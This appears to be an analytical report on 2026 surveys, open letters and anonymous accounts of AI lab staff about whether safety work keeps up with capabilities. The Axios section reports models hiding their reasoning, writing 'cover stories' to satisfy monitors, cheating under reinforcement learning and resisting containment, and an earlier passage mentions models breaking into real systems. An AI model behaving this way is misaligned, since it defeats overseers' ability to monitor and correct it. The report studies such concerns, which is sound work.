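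The critics are right that "5%" looks far more exact than it is, but they are less fair in writing that the 2023 survey leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Grace's team asked about half of its respondents to rate eleven scenarios, and 86% of them thought false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked only seventh for extreme concern. The two surveys' findings are therefore closer than their headlines suggest, since researchers in both were more troubled by how people will use AI than by what it will do by itself.

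The wording of the London team's question also frames the answers, because asking for "one thing" forces people to choose and "worries you" probably draws them towards what is already happening.

Both headline figures could be true of the same people. Suppose that 100 researchers answer both surveys. In the first, 40 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 20 at 5%, 37 at 10% and 3 at 50%, so the median is 5%. In the second, they are asked what worries them most. The 3 who said 50% name extinction, and the rest name problems such as job losses, fraud and privacy. One of the 37 works on image generation and names fake videos, because she is nearly certain that they will distort her country's next election, even though she also thinks there is a 10% chance that AI ends in disaster. The second survey's figure for extinction is therefore 3%, although 40 of the 100 put the chance of catastrophe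 at 10% or more.

The answers are consistent, but they raise a doubt about the 5% figure. A 5% chance of literal extinction, with eight billion people alive, would mean 400 million expected deaths, so anyone who took the figure at face value and ranked worries by expected harm would put extinction first. Perhaps researchers, like most people, don't rank their worries that way. Or perhaps many of them wrote 5% to mean that they couldn't rule extinction out.

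It seems common for AI researchers to see both high risks and high benefits in AI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and others, in which the largest group, 41%, held this view. Only 21% of the public did.

### Tools, agents and familiarity with the arguments

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and received 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came through the Cambridge fellowship in which Field did the study.

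He asked them to rate nine statements, and their answers tended to follow two patterns. In one, people saw AI as a controllable tool. Those who thought that catastrophic risks are overstated also tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, and that we can always turn off a system that misbehaves. In the other, people saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation. The agent view was more common among safety researchers, almost all of whom rejected the idea that turning a system off would always work.

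The most quoted result is that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the paper's tables give 77%). Agreeing with this is weaker than pessimism, because 43% of respondents also agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both, since 77 and 43 add up to 120. They presumably think people exaggerate the danger but researchers should still look into it. Only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

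Field also tested how well people knew four terms from the safety literature. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, and Intelligibberish repeated that, but in the body of the paper 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard the name. People who knew the terms were less likely to hold the tool view. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the speciality of Benton's old team at Anthropic, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

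Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. His data only modestly support this. The strongest correlation he reports between familiarity and belief is −0.30, so familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in that belief. Familiarity had almost no connection with agreeing that researchers should be concerned. When Field gave people a short passage about AI risk to read, their opinions barely changed, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test. The causation could easily run the other way, with people who already find the danger plausible going on to learn the vocabulary.

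Researchers can also doubt the risk for a more technical reason. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought that existing machine learning methods could produce AGI, and in a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. Someone who expects today's methods to fall short has little reason to worry about aligning later systems, however well they know the literature. Field's survey mostly measures how large respondents think the risk is, with some evidence on why their judgements differ.

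### Newer polls and the question of pace

The most recent poll is a small one by the news site Cybernews, which questioned 103 authors of AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026, a month after Coxon's thread. According to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a report on the Romanian technology site Playtech, nearly 40% wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, probably writing about the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development.

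That is well above the 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023, and the summer's incidents could plausibly have changed people's minds. But Grace's question was about AI progress in general and did not include stopping as an option. With 103 people, a figure of 40% could be off by ten points in either direction, even if they were a random sample of the field.

The Cybernews respondents were alarmed about self-improving AI in particular. About 30% found it very plausible that such a system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Yet nearly half expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good, while 29% expected it to be bad.

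None of these surveys directly reports whether researchers think safety methods are advancing more slowly than capabilities. Respondents who want AI to slow down may believe this, or they may be thinking about jobs. The surveys also contain little about the conduct of the frontier labs, partly because most respondents work in universities rather than at those labs. The London team's survey came closest to covering the labs' conduct. A majority of its respondents thought the technology industry has too big a role in setting research priorities, and two thirds wanted the people who create AI systems to be responsible for their effects.

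A survey could easily ask whether methods for making AI safe have improved faster or slower than AI capabilities over the past year, with "don't know" as an option. Many machine learning researchers would probably have to choose "don't know", because people unfamiliar with the methods can't judge how fast they are improving. In Field's sample, 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight, one such method.

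## What surveys of safety specialists and lab staff show

Safety specialists and frontier lab employees are better placed than most machine learning researchers to judge whether safety methods are keeping up with capabilities. Several people have surveyed one group or the other, but they have almost never asked this question. Instead, they have asked specialists how likely a catastrophe is and lab staff what they expect AI to be able to do.

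### The summit survey of February 2026

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Before the 2026 meeting, the organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%.

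The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people gave 70% or more. Some of this spread came from different interpretations of "disempowerment". One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

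The question also covered catastrophes from any cause. One attendee was thinking of wars that might follow from new technology. So the 25% can't be compared directly with the 5% that machine learning researchers gave AI Impacts, which had asked only about AI.

The median attendee expected an even chance by 2033 of AGI, which the organisers defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so dates account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates. Differing views on how well alignment was going are an obvious possible explanation for some of the rest, but the organisers didn't ask attendees to rate that.

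The organisers drew what they published on the subject from memos that attendees wrote for one another. Some attendees thought that alignment could be solvable, and that developers had largely dealt with the worrying behaviour of models trained by reinforcement learning. Others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's survival if the models were more capable. Leike and Greenblatt had a similar disagreement in early 2026. Attendees also disagreed about automated alignment research. Some considered it a workable strategy, while others asked how it differed from a plan to "build a superintelligence and hope for the best". The organisers did not report how many attendees took each side in either dispute.

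The attendees' priorities are harder to interpret. Each could choose up to three of 14 areas that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth, well behind advocacy and policy. In a separate question, they slightly favoured spending less on the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, and strongly favoured spending more on the risk of people using AI to seize power.

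These specialists may have thought that alignment was on track, that technical research already had a good share of the money, or that only laws and agreements were likely to work in the time left. Those who expected AGI by 2032 wanted more resources to address misaligned AI, and those who expected it later wanted fewer. This suggests that much of the preference for fewer resources came from people who thought there was still time, so that preference is weak evidence that specialists in general had stopped worrying about alignment.

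Critics objected to how the organisers had chosen the attendees. One guessed that the invited circle represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety, and said that widely read memos had promoted concern about human takeover before the poll. An organiser accepted that the event drew on a particular circle but doubted that the memos had much influence, since many attendees had probably answered before reading them. Another critic listed groups with different outlooks, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause. An attendee thought that about half of these groups were decently represented.

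The survey also took place five months before the Hugging Face incident, so nobody can tell from it what these people think now.

### Earlier surveys and interviews

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. MIRI is one of the oldest and most pessimistic AI safety organisations. Bensinger directly contacted MIRI researchers and people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two academic centres, at Oxford and Berkeley, passed the survey on to colleagues.

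Bensinger's first question was more directly about the adequacy of safety work than any the summit's organisers asked. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. His second question was about the same outcome caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

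| Survey | Answers | What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020, safety and governance researchers | 75 | An existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse | 10% | 23% |
| May 2021, Bensinger's first question | 44 | A drastically worse future from too little technical safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| May 2021, Bensinger's second question | 44 | A drastically worse future from AI not doing what its deployers intended | 30% | about 40% |
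| February 2026, summit attendees | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

No two rows share a question, so the medians can't show whether specialists grew more or less worried between 2020 and 2026.

Many respondents gave a higher figure for Bensinger's second question than for his first because they doubted that more research would be enough. One, who gave 26% and 66%, wrote that even if researchers solved alignment, the company that built the decisive system might apply the solution badly or not at all. The respondent also thought that alignment might always make systems less capable, so that competition would favour unaligned ones. Benton made much the same argument about competition when he left Anthropic five years later.

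The 2020 survey, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had the broadest question about AI but the lowest answer. Its question included catastrophes caused by misuse, which Bensinger's second question did not, so the 2020 figure should logically have been higher. A researcher who helped to run the 2020 survey suggested that MIRI staff had raised Bensinger's figures. They made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in his survey, and 1 of 43 in the 2020 survey. MIRI staff were more pessimistic, with a median of 70% on his second question. But when Bensinger excluded them and everyone who had named no employer, the median was still 26%.

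The answer format may also have affected the results. Participants in 2020 chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers look normal, whereas Bensinger asked for a number. But people who knew that he worked at MIRI, or who had followed the online argument that led to his survey, might have leaned towards the high figures they associated with him.

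Respondents who named OpenAI as their employer gave a median answer of 26% to his second question. This is one of the few published risk figures for lab staff, but it comes from only a handful of people, because the 22 respondents who named an employer other than MIRI were spread over four organisations. Nobody named DeepMind. He did not report a separate figure for people who had left OpenAI.

Bensinger, who worked in the field and talked to its members regularly, overestimated how pessimistic they were. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of disaster from unsolved technical safety problems above 10%. Of the 19 respondents who fitted his description, 11 (58%) did.

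*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews that a researcher working with FAR.AI held with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The researcher chose them partly for seniority and variety of opinion, and partly because they were easy to reach. All of them were at least somewhat persuaded that AI is an existential risk, and nobody from MIRI was available. Seven accepted, to some degree, the scenario in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two rejected it. The conversations covered different topics, so the other eight did not necessarily hold a view either way.

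Many of them thought a probability of catastrophe wasn't a useful thing to ask for, and their remarks on methods are more informative. Ajeya Cotra, who then worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, thought tests of a model's outward behaviour could provide up to 85% of what was needed. She thought mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what happens inside the network, might provide all of it after a breakthrough, but she doubted there was time. Hubinger thought interpretability was the only fairly robust way to find out whether a model was deceiving people. He argued that a developer can change how a model trains without knowing whether the change makes deception more or less likely.

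Ben Cottier wanted to buy time because he was not optimistic about finding good alignment strategies quickly. Alex Turner, who later resigned from Google DeepMind over military sales, thought language models had undermined the argument that AI would take over, because they usually understand what people mean from a few words. He still thought a takeover was possible if a person ordered one.

These specialists already disagreed in 2023 about most of what divides insiders now. Some have since changed their minds, or at least their emphasis, so a 2023 interview is a poor guide to what the same person thinks today. Of the 17, Garriga-Alonso had grown more hopeful by the end of 2025, and Greenblatt became more worried in 2026.

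### Polls of lab staff

Anthropic published the largest poll of a frontier lab's employees in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). In all, 1,334 employees answered the internal poll between 9 and 12 August, and the polling firm Morning Consult put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

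The poll included no safety questions. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, its five topics were capabilities, adoption, autonomy, time savings and finding new jobs. The omission is understandable, since Sacher and colleagues are mostly economists who wanted to know why forecasts of AI's economic effects differ so much. It was still a missed opportunity, because 1,334 Anthropic employees answered the poll ten days after the company disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems, and less than three weeks before it announced a partial pause in training.

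The results are relevant to the first premise of the argument for leaving, that far more capable systems are close. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese account of a Business Insider story, the median employee expected AI to be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new model by the end of 2030. If so, recursive self-improvement is a common expectation at Anthropic, and Coxon and Benton left colleagues who mostly shared their view of where the technology was going. The employees who stayed presumably disagree with them about the danger or about what to do, but the poll can't show which.

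Someone could also expect all this and be delighted, since a person who trusts AI to do 95% of the research might trust it to do the alignment research too.

Even the capability figures need some caution. The 91% covers only employees who chose to answer, and Sacher and colleagues did not weight the staff answers to match the company's make-up. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, while employees could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. Public opinion also moved quickly. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that the public's figure for a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44% when Morning Consult repeated the survey in September.

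Anthropic has also used staff opinion as safety evidence. Early in 2026 it argued that its models posed very little risk of automating research and development because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do an entry-level researcher's job. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) pointed out that the model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company was relying mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees, one of whom had never directly answered a key question. If the opinions of 16 people can support a judgement about capabilities, Anthropic could reasonably ask many more people whether its safety methods are ready.

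An earlier questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, begins by asking for the employee's name. This does little harm in a survey about how much of an employee's work involves Claude, but it would make answers unreliable in a survey about whether the company is being careless.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, has designed a survey open to any employee of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Microsoft's AI division. It developed the questions with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved them. The main part takes about five minutes and an optional second part about ten. Respondents can skip any question, including which company they work for, and AIWI advises them to use a personal device on a private network.

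An anonymous survey open to anybody with a link could fill up with journalists, pranksters or activists. AIWI has four ways of guarding against this:

- It recruits through channels that give it a first indication of who is responding.
- It looks for odd patterns in how people move through and complete the survey.
- It includes trivial questions that only somebody working inside these companies should be able to answer.
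- It removes contradictory sets of answers afterwards.

These checks would probably stop a casual intruder, but they would do less against someone who had recently left a lab and knew the trivia as well as a current employee. The checks are also in some tension with AIWI's promise of privacy, since it advertises that it collects no metadata but says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. AIWI may mean only that it records nothing that identifies a person, but a nervous employee might not assume so.

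In June 2026 AIWI was still inviting responses and planned to publish a report. Its survey covers whether employees know of concerns that somebody could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist for disclosing them. The results should therefore help in judging employers' conduct and how much pessimism goes unspoken, but they will be less useful for judging the pace of alignment research. People with something to report are also more likely to complete a 15-minute whistleblowing survey, so a high rate of concern among respondents would not mean a high rate among staff.

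### What a survey about pace would need

No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of frontier lab staff whether safety work is keeping pace with capabilities. It is difficult to reach a fair sample of staff and get honest answers from them.

A high response rate matters more than a large number of responses. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, 1,000 of them answer a survey, and 60% of those say that safety is falling behind. The 3,000 who did not answer might all disagree or all agree, so the true share could be anywhere from 15% to 90%. Now suppose the surveyors instead pick 400 employees at random and follow up until 340 have answered, again with 60% saying that safety is falling behind. The share among the 400 must then be between 51% and 66%, and it should be within about five points of the share in the whole company.

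The surveyors would also have to report safety researchers' answers separately from those of other staff. In a hypothetical company where one employee in ten is a safety researcher, if 80% of safety researchers and 40% of other staff thought safety was falling behind, the company-wide figure would be 44%. If safety researchers were more willing to reply and supplied half the answers, the survey result would be 60%. Both groups' answers are useful because safety researchers know the safety methods and the people training models know what is coming next.

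Each of the four judgements needs its own question, or respondents will use the one about pace to express general unease. Surveyors could ask half the sample whether safety is "keeping up" and the other half whether it is "falling behind", which would reveal any framing effect. Asking whether people had considered leaving, and why, would help show how often pessimism leads to resignations. The survey would have to be repeated at intervals, because a single one in August 2026 would mostly have recorded the shock of the Hugging Face incident.

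Honest answers depend on anonymity, which is hard to provide. Colleagues might recognize an answer from a senior alignment researcher at a named company, so the surveyors would have to publish results only for fairly large groups. Even then, some people would shade their answers. One participant in the 2020 survey recalled feeling odd about writing 65% where they expected respected colleagues to write 10%, although they believed the answers were anonymous.

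The companies have the staff lists needed to draw a random sample, but they have little reason to publish an awkward result, especially while preparing to sell shares. Outsiders such as AIWI would publish one but have to find their own respondents. An outside evaluator with the employee-like access that Amodei promised in September might be able to survey a random sample and publish the results, if the company allowed it.

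## What open letters and anonymous staff accounts show

No fair poll of lab staff exists, so the largest public record of their opinions about safety is the list of people who signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". By early August 2026, 1,324 people at AI companies had signed it, almost as many as answered Anthropic's staff poll that month. Signatures are harder to interpret than poll answers because people often sign letters they only partly agree with.

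### Earlier letters

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement covers the size of the risk but none of the other three judgements, so an executive who was certain that his company would solve alignment could have signed it sincerely.

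The June 2024 "Right to Warn" letter was about the companies' conduct and objected to non-disparagement agreements. Eleven of its 13 signers were current or former OpenAI staff, and the other two worked or had worked at Google DeepMind, according to Robins-Early in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*. None of the chief executives signed it. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that the signers wanted protection from retaliation when they spoke about the technology's "serious risks". They argued that employees had to be free to speak because governments were not yet overseeing the companies effectively.

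In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, but anyone could sign, so the total is weak evidence about the labs. The three lab chief executives who had signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that required nothing of them did not sign this call to ban what their companies were trying to build.

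### The text of "Pacing the Frontier"

In the letter of 28 July 2026, the signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI progress in all companies and countries together. They write that the leading companies think they are close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that society may then need more time. Competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, they argue, and nobody has yet built these tools.

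They don't describe the tools. Some commenters had ideas. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to start with more openness about training runs and models that companies use only internally. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, wanted careful measurements of risk instead of arbitrary thresholds.

The signers do not ask anyone to slow down now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause, and Fortune (2026) called its language "notably careful and slightly vague". The text doesn't mention extinction, and it treats loss of control as a future risk, so someone who thinks safety research is keeping up today could sign if they thought automated research might change that.

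Nate Soares of MIRI criticized the letter clause by clause for "softpedaling". If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, he wrote, the authorities would close it, and nobody would issue a statement about its potential for better commutes. He also thought the phrase "emerging risks" was ambiguous, since a reader might think of models hacking other companies while a signer had in mind machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but thought it was right, because a letter that said "stop" would have lost many signatures. He may well be right about tactics, but the ambiguity makes the letter less useful as evidence, because a signature reveals less about the signer's views when people with different views can sign the same text.

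OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Amodei and other senior executives signed it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters the day after the launch that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. So signing it was not an act of dissent, unlike signing "Right to Warn". An OpenAI engineer who signed was publicly agreeing with her chief executive, which takes little courage and might even help her career.

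### How many employees signed

The letter had 1,134 signers on launch day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 a day later. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gives 1,324 for 2 August and mentions Ilya Sutskever among the signers. About 86% of those 1,324 had signed before the letter was public, presumably because a colleague or an organiser asked them to. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior staff, which would make the list impressive but a poor sample.

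The copy of the list that akrolsmir made on launch day has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. Of these, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta, and 18 from smaller companies such as Thinking Machines. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was missing from the list.

Converting these numbers into percentages of staff requires headcounts, and the available ones disagree. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September, based on the company's share prospectus. Palazzolo's *OpenAI*, an organisation chart published by The Information, gives roughly 4,500 for OpenAI in mid-July. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reprinted, used LinkedIn and got more than twice as many.

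| Company | Signers at launch | Headcount | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,300 (prospectus, September) | 10.1% |
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 (LinkedIn, July) | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | About 4,500 (The Information, July) | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 (LinkedIn, July) | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 (Google DeepMind only, LinkedIn, July) | At most 1.9% |

LinkedIn probably overcounts staff. Its July figure for Anthropic was higher than the company's own figure for September, even though Anthropic was hiring fast in between. But 4,500 is probably too low for OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported the same number in March, along with a plan to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. If hiring was steady, OpenAI had about 6,000 people in late July, and about 5.5% of them signed.

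The figure for Google is an upper limit because many of its signers worked in other parts of the company, such as its cloud business. Meta's 62 signers are a tiny share of its tens of thousands of employees, and the share of its AI staff who signed can't be calculated without a count of that staff.

About one in ten Anthropic employees signed, which is a lot for an open letter. It is hard to say what the rest thought. Some may have found the request too weak or distrusted the US government, and a new salesperson may not have heard about it in time. The signers include recruiters and account managers as well as alignment researchers, so not all of them were able to judge safety methods.

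### What 70 signers wrote

Seventy signers added a public comment. The table counts each comment under every one of the four judgements it expresses. Many comments are vague, and another reader would classify several of them differently.

| Judgement | Comments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the risk | About 25 | Luke Bennett, Anthropic: "a very dark future" if people get this wrong |
| State of safety methods | 5 | Xerxes Dotiwalla, Google: nobody can yet test whether an AI will keep behaving well when it matters |
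| Methods' pace against capabilities | 8 | Michael Tontchev, Meta: technical controls are "not on track to be ready" |
| Companies' conduct | 6 | Jon Wolverton, Google: competition pushes all the labs to minimise work on catastrophic risks |

About half the comments express none of the four views. Ali Egal of Anthropic wrote only "Think of all we love", and his colleague Teddy Lee wrote only that seat belts and speed limits save lives. Others just wanted governments to cooperate.

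Even the eight comments about pace are mostly cautious. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks "may fail to keep up". Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks, and expected them to hit a problem that needs more time. He seemed to think they were keeping up, though barely. Only Tontchev and Mathieu Lariviere, both at Meta, wrote that safety was already off track or that a gap was growing, and Lariviere meant the gap between capabilities and governance. About as many signers worried that society, rather than safety research, could not keep up.

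Zachary Kenton, who leads a Google team working on ways to supervise advanced AI, wanted time for a more hopeful reason. He called oversight "a tractable problem" that needed more research to become robust. A slowdown appeals most to people who, like him, think an extra year would produce something useful.

Only one commenter, Swante Scholz of Google, criticised his own employer by name or description. He worried that "my company" was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. The other commenters who criticised conduct blamed the industry or the competition that drives it.

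Two Anthropic employees signed the same open letter with different views of the danger. Jeremy Hadfield did not believe the pace of AI development was dangerous yet, but he had seen it put pressure on labs to cut corners, and he thought having the option to slow down was "a no-brainer". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager in operations, wrote that the industry was trying to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to keep them under control. She called this "an insane and suicidal thing to do", especially with no international rules in place. The two would probably have disagreed about whether Anthropic should stop training new models that week.

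Other signers disagreed about the remedy. Carroll could imagine needing an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt to control the pace could do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather somebody plan it carefully than improvise it in a crisis. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing down while its competitors advanced. Michael Thiessen of Google wanted to work with China. At Anthropic, Grace Atwood wanted companies to keep up the pace of research but direct more of it toward safety.

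The list also includes people who disagreed in public about alignment. Among them are Leike, who had written in January that he had never been so optimistic, and Hubinger, who was "very worried" about later models. Coxon, Engels, Chughtai and Robinson signed before they resigned. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, also signed. He explained that AI models were doing more of his team's work every month and that he thought it prudent to be able to slow down.

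Some people signed mainly to signal to one another. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the letter would establish common knowledge that labs might need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner of Google similarly said that coordination becomes possible once people at the labs and in both countries see that the others want to slow down too. This is a sensible reason to sign regardless of how one thinks safety research is going.

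Mowshowitz concluded from the letter that many employees expect AI research to accelerate soon and that "they are terrified". The letter and its comments support the claim about acceleration well but the claim about terror less, since only three or four of the 70 commenters described being afraid. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path that didn't include a negotiated slowdown, and an anonymous Anthropic employee was terrified that society wasn't prepared.

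People may well sound calmer in public than they feel. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon as saying that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he heard them "express fear privately". Anonymous signers could have been franker at little risk, but only five of the 267 left a comment. The commenters are also not typical of the signers, since Meta employees supplied about 5% of the signatures and 20% of the comments.

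### The Axios investigation

Four months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the private debates inside the two companies. They told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. In internal tests the models had been difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain or control.

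The sources said the gap between what the best systems can do and people's ability to control them was still widening. Very few of the July signers had said this so directly. The sources attributed the gap to reinforcement learning, which can teach models to cheat, and to reasoning that is getting harder to monitor. Some models had hidden their reasoning entirely or written a "cover story" to satisfy the monitor. One researcher said that if developers keep making models smarter until they are smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

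This is close to what Pachocki had argued under his own name, and Hubinger had written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Mills's article therefore adds little to the technical case. It is more useful as evidence of how far the worry had spread and what staff thought of their bosses. Many feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several thought they had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Marks, however, had said in September that concern rises with seniority. Both accounts could be right if Marks meant senior researchers and Mills's sources meant the people who run the business.

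Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. They also debated whether companies should keep frontier models for internal use only. The public would then be safer from misuse, but the companies would still be running models they might not control, and fewer outsiders could examine them. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI had raised part of this objection in his comment on the July letter, warning that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced capabilities out of outsiders' sight.

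Anthropic's spokesperson agreed, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson said the company's responsibility began in training and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. In the replies Mills printed, neither company disputed that staff held these views. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* noted that the article included no executive's answer to the allegation about profits.

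The word "ever" in the article's headline, "models too powerful to ever release", goes further than the reporting, because some sources thought the problem was fixable.

### What anonymous sources can establish

Anonymous sources are better evidence that something happened than of how many people hold a view. If a model wrote a false account of its reasoning, one person who read the transcript can know it, and several who read it separately can convince a careful reporter. The main danger is that the sources all heard the story from the same colleague.

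Mills's two dozen sources make it unlikely that only a handful of people are worried, but they don't show whether the worried are a vocal minority or a majority. OpenAI and Anthropic together had something like 10,000 to 12,000 employees by the autumn. If 5% of 10,000 thought the newest models could not be released safely, that would be 500 people, and a reporter with good contacts could find two dozen of them just as easily as if 60% thought so. Some of Mills's sources worked outside the two companies, and she did not say how many.

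The sources who said "many" were estimating what their colleagues think. People are not very good at this, partly because they talk most to those who agree with them. Even Bensinger overestimated his own field's pessimism in 2021. A worried researcher whose friends at work are also worried could easily make the same mistake about a company of 5,000.

Some other evidence supports Mills's article. In August a source had already told Axios of "a lot of real concern internally". Andrew Curran, a commentator who knows people at the labs, thought that attitudes there had begun to shift in June, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. He attributed the shift to internal tests in which models had become more capable and more persistent. This too is one person's impression of his acquaintances, but if he is right, staff were reacting mainly to what they saw at work rather than to the news.

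Anthropic's employees had no obvious financial reason to call a reporter at the time, although readers sometimes suspect that talk of dangerously powerful models is advertising. The company had recently listed its shares, and many employees owned some. On the morning the article appeared, the price fell below the listing price for the first time. The article may have had little to do with this, since AI shares in general were falling that month.

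Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded that Americans should hear from these employees directly. A hearing would show who they were and what they had seen, and lawmakers could ask how they knew what their colleagues thought.

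## Whether safety work is falling behind capabilities

Outsiders can't examine the models and transcripts that Mills's sources described. But labs, government testers and nonprofits published a good deal in 2026, and some of it is relevant to whether safety work is keeping up.

### Measuring capabilities and measuring safety

METR measures AI capabilities by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a time horizon of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. In January METR had estimated a doubling time since 2023 of 130.8 days (4.3 months), or about sevenfold growth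 a year.

The UK AI Security Institute makes a similar estimate for hacking. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two models released soon afterwards exceeded the faster trend.

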